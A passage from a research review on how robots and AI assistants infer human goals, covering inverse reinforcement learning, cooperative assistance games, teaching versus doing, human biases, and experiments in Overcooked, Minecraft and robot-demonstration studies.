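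They also varied how optimal the robot expects the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected moderate noise. The two-place example shows why. At β = 0, the robot expects her to spend five minutes in each place whatever she prefers, so it learns nothing from her. As the robot's model approaches exact optimality, she can also teach it less. At β = 50, it expects her to spend practically all her time in A whether A is better by 0.2 or by 1, so she cannot show it which is true.

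To use the rule, the demonstrator has to know the robot's features and its value of β. The simulated teacher knew both, but few users of a real robot would.

### Soup or a sandwich

Malik and colleagues' cooking game has no separate teaching phase, so the human has to teach the robot while she works. In the simplest version, she wants either a sandwich (one unit of meat and two of bread) or tomato soup (one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes). In each round, she and the robot can each add one unit of an ingredient or nothing. They earn a reward of 1 if they make what she wants and 0 otherwise.

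To solve larger versions of this game, Malik and colleagues changed the Bellman equation. A plan for the robot consists of its next action a_R and a further plan for each action a_H that the human might take. Once a program has such a plan, it can calculate what each action is worth to her:

Q_H(s, a_H) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′ with the plan that the robot follows after a_H. The value of the whole plan is then

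V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) Q_H(s, a_H),

where the state s includes her goal and π_H is the probability that she takes each action. If she is rational, π_H puts all the probability on her best action, but it can also follow the Boltzmann formula or any other rule based on her Q-values.

The new method removes the exponential growth in the coordinator's options. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

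The solutions contain signals that nobody programmed. The robot begins by adding meat, which both recipes need. The human adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Someone cooking alone would gain nothing by waiting, but here the robot can infer from it that she has no use for tomatoes. Waiting doesn't keep them from finishing the sandwich, because two players can add four units in two rounds and a sandwich needs only three.

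An IRL robot assumes that the person cooks as if alone and picks at random among the ingredients she needs, which are meat and bread for a sandwich, or meat, bread and tomato for soup. If she adds bread, the robot puts the probability of a sandwich at 60%, because someone who wants a sandwich picks bread half the time and someone who wants soup picks it only a third of the time. With one round left, the robot can't choose an ingredient that works for both dishes, because soup now needs a tomato from each player and a single tomato spoils a sandwich.

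In games with three ingredients and different numbers of recipes, pairs that used IRL failed up to half the time, while pairs that used CIRL always made the right dish.

### Which player has to change?

That comparison changes both players at once. To separate their effects, Malik and colleagues paired four kinds of simulated human with four robots in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. "Noisy" in the table means Boltzmann-rational. The figures show how often each pair made the right dish.

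| Human's behaviour | CIRL robot, expects no noise | CIRL robot, expects noise | IRL robot, expects no noise | IRL robot, expects noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, not noisy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Teaches, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Acts as if alone, not noisy | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Acts as if alone, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

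Most of the gain comes from the human. The pair's success rate rises from 70% to 100% if she starts to teach an IRL robot that expects no noise, but only to 74% if she keeps acting as if alone and a CIRL robot replaces the IRL robot. That small rise must be chance, because the IRL robot already has exactly the right model of her when she acts as if alone, so no other robot can do better on average. The robot doesn't need to know that she is teaching, because even an IRL robot can work out that someone who adds tomatoes doesn't want a sandwich.

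The exception is the IRL robot that expects noise, with which even a perfect teacher succeeds only 75% of the time. If β is 1 and the most she can earn is 1, the robot assumes she is at most 2.7 times as likely to choose a useful ingredient as a ruinous one, so it treats her choice of tomatoes as weak evidence. Expecting some noise helped the robot in the navigation test, probably because the human there had to convey how much better one place was than another. Here the teacher only has to indicate which of a few distinct recipes she wants, and expecting noise just makes the robot less sure of what her choices mean.

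A robot that wrongly expects teaching loses nothing in this task, but it lost a quarter of its average earnings in the block game, so the size of the loss depends on the task. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test with ten versions each of the teaching and non-teaching human, half of them biased towards waiting.

A signal's effect also depends on how carefully the robot thinks the human chose it. Lazarski and Fisac calculated this for the block game. If the robot starts with a 20% belief in the wide shape, a block at the side can raise an IRL robot's belief only to a third, as before. A robot that expects signals can become certain, but their formulas give a belief of 31% if it assumes her β is 1, and 71% if it assumes 5. It will build the wide shape only if it assumes a β of at least about 2.7.

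Her signal also relies on her assuming that the robot sometimes makes mistakes. If she assumes an IRL robot with a β of 1, starting at the side is better by 0.92 when she wants the wide shape. If she assumes a β of 10, the robot will almost certainly build the tall shape whatever she does, and the difference shrinks to less than 0.003. A perfectly rational person, the case that Lazarski and Fisac's theorem covers, would still act on that difference, but it seems unlikely that anyone else would.

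### When the robot designs the maze

A robot can also get better evidence by changing its own behaviour. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* tests this in a game called Maze-Maker, in which a cart stands in a seven-by-seven grid of rooms with locked doors. At each step the learner can unlock two of the four doors around the cart, and the human can try to move the cart through one of them. Only the human knows which rooms hold the three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3. Before each episode the learner announces its whole policy, so the human knows which doors will open and can plan the best route. The learner's choice of doors therefore determines the maze in which it observes her.

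Amin and Singh's observer also learned by moving walls, but this learner is meant to help at the same time. After each episode, it randomly picks a reward function that fits everything she has done so far, then opens the doors that would be best under that guess. A bad guess can lead to an unhelpful maze, but her route through it may contradict the guess, in which case the learner discards it. The paper proves that the average loss per episode shrinks to zero if she always responds optimally, chooses at random between equally good responses, and could contradict any guess that leads to poor cooperation.

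In the simulations, a few episodes were enough to bring the loss well below that of Ng and Russell's approach, which used the demonstrator's complete policy in a single maze. In a second test, the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, and the learner saw only short recordings, about ten steps long on average, without knowing her rationality parameter β. More recordings from the same maze improved the learner's estimate, but recordings from new mazes improved it much more. Both results also held in randomly generated worlds with 200 states.

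The human in this game takes the learner's policy into account only to earn as much as she can in the current episode, not to teach it. The learner includes its own policy when it calculates her Q-values, so in the kitchen it would not take her waiting as a sign that she dislikes coffee. In the more natural case, she doesn't know the robot's policy in advance and only sees what it does. The paper leaves that case for later work.

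### Demonstrators with biases

Instructive demonstrations work because they vary more with the reward than expert demonstrations do. Some human errors also make behavior vary more with the reward. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulate biased people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person ignores rewards more than a few steps away.

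The first simulations used 20 random worlds with ten states each and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the demonstrator's exact bias. Every bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength at which 30 steps of behaviour were more informative than 30 steps from a perfectly rational demonstrator. A certain degree of optimism was the most informative. Many other strengths made inference worse, so the result does not show that biases usually help.

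A driving simulation shows how people can reveal more about their reward function when they plan less far ahead. A driver has to merge between two cars, and an observer has to infer which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the reward function. One who plans only three or five steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them, and merges otherwise. The observer's average log loss, which is higher when the observer gives the truth less probability, corresponds to a probability of 50% for the true reward function with three-step planning, 44% with five and 25% with seven, which is the same as guessing at random.

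All this depends on the observer knowing the person's bias. When it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it could draw worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a large one further off. The observer concludes that the large one can't be worth much more to her. But in many cases a roughly correct model was enough. An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task.

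### Learning the bias from data

If nobody knows the demonstrator's bias, a program could try to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, and then searched for the rewards that would make the network produce the observed behaviour. In one version, the program was given the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 training tasks. In another, it was given none. The network started out as an optimal planner, and the program then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

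The tasks were 14-by-14 grids with seven reward squares. The 12 simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, five with different biases, and a Boltzmann-noisy version of each of these six. The table shows how much reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Demonstrator | Assumes optimality, exact planner | Assumes Boltzmann noise, network | Learns the bias, some rewards known | Learns the bias, no rewards known |
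|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Gives in to temptation | 96.1 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Short-sighted | 87.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Noisy | 8.7 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy and gives in to temptation | 47.7 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Average of all 12 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the bias gave the best averages. But the network plans only approximately, which lowered performance by about ten points even with an optimal demonstrator. For the demonstrators without noise, using an exact planner and wrongly assuming optimality did better than either learning method. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from approximate planning.

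A wrong model looks less harmful in these results than in Chan and colleagues' results, perhaps because the tests measure different things. A robot in Shah and colleagues' grids does well if it finds the best square and stays there, and a biased person who eventually reaches that square has shown the robot where to go. The log loss in Chan and colleagues' test also counts errors about all the other rewards.

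Shah and colleagues also ran the version without known rewards from a random start instead of starting it from an optimal planner. It earned 2.6% of the possible reward, a failure that Armstrong and Mindermann's proof explains. Yet it was the best at predicting behaviour, so a researcher who chose between the two versions by their predictions would have picked the one with worthless rewards. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

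In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on many tasks with known rewards to predict the reward for any state directly from recorded behaviour, without a model of the planner. The network's prediction is roughly the average true reward across the training tasks in which people behaved the same way. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, a robot that maximises this average does as well as is possible from the behaviour alone. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method came close to the maximum with every demonstrator.

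They also tested it on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks. In the hardest test, the arm had to pick up an object and place it, but the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal. On a scale where 0 is no progress and 1 is the goal, robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for those trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less, though they had no labelled tasks to learn from. In a simpler reaching task, the method worked even when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, because the network can learn to correct a consistent error.

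The known rewards provide information that behaviour alone can't. Researchers can get these rewards for simple tasks by telling people what to fetch, but they can't get them for what people want in general. The method also assumes that people behave the same way when the robot is in use as they did during training. This is doubtful in a collaboration, because people have a reason to change what they do once the robot starts to help.

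### Simulated people who fit the model

Chan and colleagues simulate people because researchers can't choose which biases a real person has or check an inferred reward function against the true one. But a simulated person follows a rule that the researchers wrote, usually one of the rules under test. The teacher in the navigation test plans around the robot's learning method. The simulated humans in the cooking game follow the CIRL solution or the IRL assumption, except for noise and a bias that the researchers added. Such tests can measure what a robot gains if people teach, or loses if they don't, but they can't show which row of Malik and colleagues' table describes real people.

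Testing each robot with simulated humans it wasn't designed for reduces this problem a little. When Laidlaw and colleagues tried assistants with eight different simulated builders in Minecraft, the assistants trained with rational or Boltzmann-rational builders did worst. But all eight builders were still programs, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) cites earlier evidence that agents do poorly with real people, especially on cooperative tasks, if they learn only by playing with other programs and have no model of human biases.

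## Experiments with people who show, teach and collaborate

In Malik and colleagues' simulations, human-robot pairs made the right dish far more often when the simulated human taught the robot than when she cooked as if alone. Experiments with real people can show whether people teach robots this way, and whether a robot benefits from expecting them to.

### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who did a task with people who showed someone else how to do it. In their model, a doer follows the Boltzmann formula, and an observer infers the reward function R from the doer's path by Bayesian IRL. A teacher imagines this observer and chooses a path with probability

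P(path | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | path)^α,

where α sets how strongly she favours the most informative path.

Suppose she stands in the bottom middle square of a grid three squares wide and two high. Her goal is the top left corner, and the only other possible goal is the top right corner. She can go left and then up, or up and then left. Both routes take two steps, so a doer has no reason to prefer either. Going left first is clearer to an observer, because someone heading for the right corner might also start by going up. If the observer expects one wrong turn in ten, the route that starts by going left makes him 98% sure that she wants the left corner, and the other route makes him 90% sure. With α = 1, she picks the clearer route only 52% of the time. With α = 20, she picks it 83% of the time.

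The first experiment used a larger grid with three possible goals and 60 online workers, one of whom Ho and colleagues excluded because of missing data. Everyone knew which goal held the reward. The doers earned a bonus for reaching it. The showers earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their route. The showers chose the clearer routes more often than the doers, even though reaching the goal was enough to reveal its location.

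In the second experiment, 60 people crossed a grid of coloured squares to a goal worth 10 points. White squares were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan squares could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. People in the showing group knew that someone else would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus.

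| Average per person | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: clearer routes, out of 3 | 1.05 | 1.82 |
| First experiment: swerving routes to the third goal | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Second experiment: variety of coloured squares visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Second experiment: share of visits on coloured squares, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Second experiment: returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

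All five differences are statistically significant. The model predicted all of them except the swerving, which Ho and colleagues think people may have used to signal that they were now heading straight for the goal. People in the showing group also looped back and forth between safe colours, which makes no sense for someone who only wants to reach the goal.

These detours took the teachers extra time but lost them no points, because safe squares carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about the same on their own grids. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people will give up reward to teach, as the woman in the paperclips game must. The learner was also another person, and people may teach a robot differently.

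Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL program, which assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. It inferred the rewards more accurately from the people who were showing. A teacher who walks over orange squares shows that they are safe, while a doer who walks straight across white squares reveals little about the orange ones. It helped that Ho and colleagues didn't allow the program to give any colour a positive reward. Without that limit, it might have assigned one to orange when someone kept returning to orange squares.

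### Which mistake costs more?

A robot can be designed to expect people to teach it, but it may then misinterpret someone who is only doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether this mistake is worse than treating a teacher as someone who is only doing the task.

In their example, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. Walking on the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a doer walks on it half the time, but a teacher always does, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and then sees someone take the pavement. It lowers its belief that the grass is allowed from a half to a third if it assumes the person is a doer, and to zero if it assumes the person is a teacher. Zero is far too confident if the person was just walking home.

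Milli and Dragan prove that the second kind of mistake is never the cheaper one. Let H₀ be a doer and R₀ the robot that responds best to her. Let H₁ be a teacher, meaning someone who does at least as well with R₀ as the doer does, and R₁ the robot that responds best to the teacher. If U is the payoff that the human and robot share, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best reply to a teacher, the second because of how H₁ is defined, and the third because R₀ is the best reply to a doer. The average earnings in the block game follow this order. The proof alone isn't enough to decide which robot to build, since that also depends on how many people teach.

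Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. Each robot had to pick the right reward function out of the eight. The robot that modeled people as doing the task did better with people who were doing it, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, it also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. The robot that modeled people as teaching had done better with simulated teachers who followed the teaching model exactly.

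One explanation is that some people who were asked to teach did not. The model of doing was the better fit for 89.7% of the doers, but the model of teaching was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%. This was still higher than the other robot's accuracy, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

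Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' steps much better than either model alone, but a robot that used it was no better at inferring the rewards. They also prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. In their counterexample, a woman drinks tea on three mornings and coffee on six, and an observer sees her take a teacup, the milk or a mug.

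| | Teacup | Milk | Mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea mornings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee mornings | 0 | 2 | 4 |

An accurate model predicts that she takes the milk on a third of her coffee mornings, and an inaccurate one predicts two thirds. If the observer initially thinks that tea and coffee are equally likely, then after seeing her take the milk, he gives coffee a probability of 1/2 under the accurate model and 2/3 under the inaccurate one. The inaccurate model gives the better answer, since she had chosen coffee on two of the three milk mornings. Its error cancels out the observer's mistaken belief that she drinks tea as often as coffee.

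These results weaken the case for robots that expect to be taught, but they come from one task and one model of how people teach. Both robots still inferred more from the teachers than from the doers, which supports having people teach. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of designing them to expect teaching.

### Twelve people cook with two robots

In that comparison, neither robot was present when people gave their demonstrations. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study in which people played the cooking game with a virtual robot and could see how it responded. The robot moved first, and there were only two rounds, so nobody could finish a dish alone. The researchers told each person which recipe to make from the robot's list of two to five possible recipes.

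The 12 participants were 10 men and 2 women aged 18 to 25, and nearly all had a technical background. Each played four games with a CIRL robot, whose design assumes that the person is teaching it, and four with an IRL robot, whose design doesn't. The researchers described the CIRL robot as a "student" and the IRL robot as an "observer" that would learn by watching.

Over all the games, the CIRL robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The robot was clearly better with five recipes and no better with two, three or four. Each of the 12 people played only one five-recipe game with each robot, so that result rests on 24 games. Ten people preferred the CIRL robot, and nine found it easier to work with. One said she felt the team had succeeded with the IRL robot only because some of the problems were so simple.

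Malik and colleagues introduce the study as very preliminary but later describe its results as strong evidence that CIRL works better in practice. The first description is more accurate. The labels told participants which robot was meant to be taught, which may have influenced how they rated the two. The labels also removed the uncertainty that worried Milli and Dragan, because each participant knew what the robot expected.

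Many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she always picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". If most people did this, they were teaching the IRL robot too, and the difference between the robots came from how well each used the teaching.

### Overcooked and the optimal partner

A person and a machine can also fail to work together when both know the goal. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish. Both score 20 points for each soup. The agent doesn't have to infer what its partner wants, so the game tests the assumption of near-optimality only as a way to predict what the partner will do next.

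Expecting a perfect opponent is safe in a competitive game. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects to earn 3, and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects to earn 8, but gets 1, the worst possible outcome, if the partner makes a mistake.

Carroll and colleagues trained one kind of agent by letting it play with copies of itself, and another by letting a small population of agents play with one another. Both kinds learn to play as if their partner were as skilled as they are and had the same habits. To train a third kind, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. A program learned to imitate the players in half of the recordings, and the agent then learned to score as highly as possible with this program as its partner.

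Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the rest. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the agent trained with itself (p = 0.01) and the one trained in a population (p < 0.01). Before this analysis, Carroll and colleagues had removed 41 games, many because people were getting in the agent's way or testing its limits instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over the agent trained with itself fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

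In one kitchen, the agent trained with itself used only the top pot. It would wait for its human partner to serve the soup from that pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it would only go round in one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. People soon learned to avoid these collisions, which is probably why the agent scored better with them than with simulated partners.

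Using a rough model of people did not always help. In simulations, Carroll and colleagues also tested agents that planned each move by predicting their partner's actions. An agent did well with an exact model of its partner. With a slightly different model, the agent and its partner could get stuck repeating the same moves for the rest of the game, and they scored far worse.

### Human-AI coordination since 2019

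These agents are now mainly of historical interest. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study with 25 people in which players in the ring-shaped kitchen scored higher on average with one agent than with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The developers trained that agent with partners that followed different conventions, such as which way to walk round the ring.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers on Overcooked, almost all about agents that train and play in the same kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had suspected that an agent trained in many kitchens would have to learn more general habits, and might then work well with people even if it had only played with itself. Zhang and colleagues cite later research that found this does help. They varied the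 partners as well as the kitchens. They first trained a population of agents, each playing with itself, in thousands of randomly generated kitchens, and kept copies from early in training to serve as clumsy partners. A new agent then practised with all of them while learning to predict what would happen next in the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner.

Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens where it had never trained. Four of the other agents had trained in those kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable. It had trained without any recordings of people. An agent that has practised with a wide enough range of partners can therefore drop the assumption of an optimal partner without having an accurate model of people.

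People are still harder for AI agents to play with than other programs are. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents in 60-second games with 40 people. Scores were generally lower than when the agents played with other programs, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience with the game. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) followed players over repeated games. Pairs of people gradually improved as they worked out a shared strategy, while human-AI pairs stayed at the same level, although the people in them began to serve more of the dishes and leave the onions to the AI.

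Training an agent with partners who differ in skill but not in preferences does not prepare it for a partner who wants something unexpected. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained this way ignored the player's preference and added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless.

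### Building houses in Minecraft

An assistant in Minecraft has a much harder inference problem, because it doesn't know which house the player wants. Before Laidlaw and colleagues, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues' game has a building site of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, where each place can hold one of ten types of block (including air), and the assistant has more than 20,000 possible actions at each step. The reward is 1 for each correct change to the site and -1 for each wrong one. An assistant that considers only the immediate reward should therefore place a block whenever it is more than 50% sure that the block belongs there.

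Standard reinforcement learning produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to look several moves ahead and choose the assistant's action.

This requires a model of the player. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of the sessions alone and half with an experienced player as assistant. They used the recordings to test several models, including two that learned only from the reward function, one a strong planner and the other roughly Boltzmann-rational. The first column of figures in the table shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model assigned to people's next actions when they were building alone.

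| Model of the player | Probability of people's real actions | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational | 0.0005% | 96% | 99% |
| Strong planner | 0.1% | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 15% | 17% | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 14% | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

The two reward-based models build more than twice as fast as people do in the first five minutes, and they predict people's actions very poorly. Choosing at random among 20,000 actions would have predicted people better than the Boltzmann-style model did. Pure imitation predicts single actions best, but its small errors add up and it builds too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combined model, which keeps the assumption that people pursue a reward and adds evidence about how they do so. It plans towards the goal but prefers actions that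 people tend to take.

The recordings also provide a small test of whether people with an assistant act as if they were alone. An imitation model trained only on people building alone gave a typical probability of 11.6% to the actions of people who had an assistant. A model trained on people with an assistant gave 12.7%. This small difference suggests that people mostly acted the same way in both cases. But a few informative actions, such as breaking one wrong block and leaving the rest to the assistant, would hardly affect this average. There were also only nine sessions of each kind.

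Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on imitation. The first works like the autocomplete in a code editor. It learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the player's next action without knowing the goal, and it acts when it is confident of that prediction. The second had further training to copy the experienced human assistant. A simulated player needed 245 actions to build the house alone. The two imitation-based assistants saved about five actions, and AssistanceZero saved about 65. AssistanceZero built 26% of the house itself, compared with less than 3% for each of the others. The second assistant had only nine recorded sessions of the human assistant to learn from, so more might have narrowed the gap.

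In a study with real players, sixteen people then built one assigned house five times each, first for practice, then once alone and once each with the imitation-based assistant, AssistanceZero and a human expert. The order of the last four varied because people get faster at a house they have already built. Players didn't know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the imitation-based assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

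*MindZero* (2026) tests the value of goal inference more directly. Twelve people did four simulated household tasks, alone and with a helper. The helper's method stayed the same, and only the language model that inferred the person's goals changed. With a small standard model, people finished 2.6% faster than they did alone. With the same model after training to infer goals, they were 19.7% faster, and with the larger Gemini 3 Flash, 23.4% faster. The last two figures have standard errors of more than 6 points, so it's unclear which of those two models was better, but both figures are much higher than the first.

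Other researchers have begun to apply assistance games to chatbots. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the assistant decides whether to ask the user a question or get on with the task. Language models play the users, each with a given goal, and no people take part. To make the test more realistic, the assistant's model of the user differs from the program that plays the user.

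### Learning to teach a robot

People who want to teach a robot may not know how. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) first showed in simulation that demonstrations can succeed at a task but still teach it poorly. They wrote programs that successfully grasped an object or inserted a peg in every demonstration. A robot that learned from demonstrations that varied in path, grip angle or timing succeeded 70 percentage points less often, on average, than one that learned from consistent demonstrations.

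They then recruited 20 people with no knowledge of robotics. Half practised with a headset that displayed a corridor for the hand to follow, the right way to grip the object and a speed limit. The other half practised just as much without this guidance. Afterwards everyone gave 30 new demonstrations of each task without guidance, and a robot learned from each person's demonstrations separately. Robots that learned from the guided group had success rates 63 percentage points higher on simple block tasks and 55 points higher on a longer one. Two months later, without further practice, the guided group's advantage was 24 points on a task with an obstacle and 39 points on picking up fruit.

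All the demonstrations in the study with people were also successful, so the untrained group taught badly even though they did the task well. Practice alone wasn't enough to make them good teachers. This is evidence that people don't learn to teach well just because they want the robot to learn.

The robots in Sun and colleagues' study copied actions and did not infer rewards, and they did best with demonstrations that were all alike. Ho and colleagues' teachers helped an IRL program by wandering over as many safe colours as possible, but a robot that copies actions would learn to wander too. Teachers therefore need to know whether a learner copies actions or infers rewards.

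Researchers often give demonstrators some of this knowledge in advance. For *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people recorded 168 demonstrations by guiding a robot arm by hand, with a joystick or with gestures. They first received practical tips, such as to keep a cable in contact with its fixtures while wrapping it. Such demonstrations are useful for training robots, but they are weaker evidence of how people would demonstrate a task without advice.

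### Assigned goals and short games

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what people should want. Ho and colleagues told people which colours were safe, Malik and colleagues handed out recipes, and Laidlaw and colleagues assigned each player a house. Unlike the studies of taxi drivers, these experiments therefore have a true reward function to compare with the inferred one. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as whether someone has been asked to teach, and see what difference it makes.

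A person who has been given a recipe knows exactly what she is supposed to make, but someone planning her own kitchen may have only a vague idea of what she wants, change her mind when she sees the first cupboard, or want two things that don't fit together. None of these studies tests whether people can teach such a goal or whether a robot can infer it. Some of Carroll and colleagues' players pursued a goal of their own, which was to find out how the agent would react, and the researchers removed those players' games from the main analysis.

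The collaborations were also short. The games of Overcooked lasted a few hundred moves, each person in the cooking pilot played eight two-round games, and the Minecraft players built one house a few times. Sun and colleagues' participants came back after two months, but they had not used the robot in between. Someone who lives with a robot for a year has more reason to teach it well at the start, because she will benefit for longer. She may also get tired of teaching, learn to work around the robot's mistakes or gradually leave more of the work to it. In each case, the same action would mean something different than before, and a robot still using its first model of her would misinterpret it.
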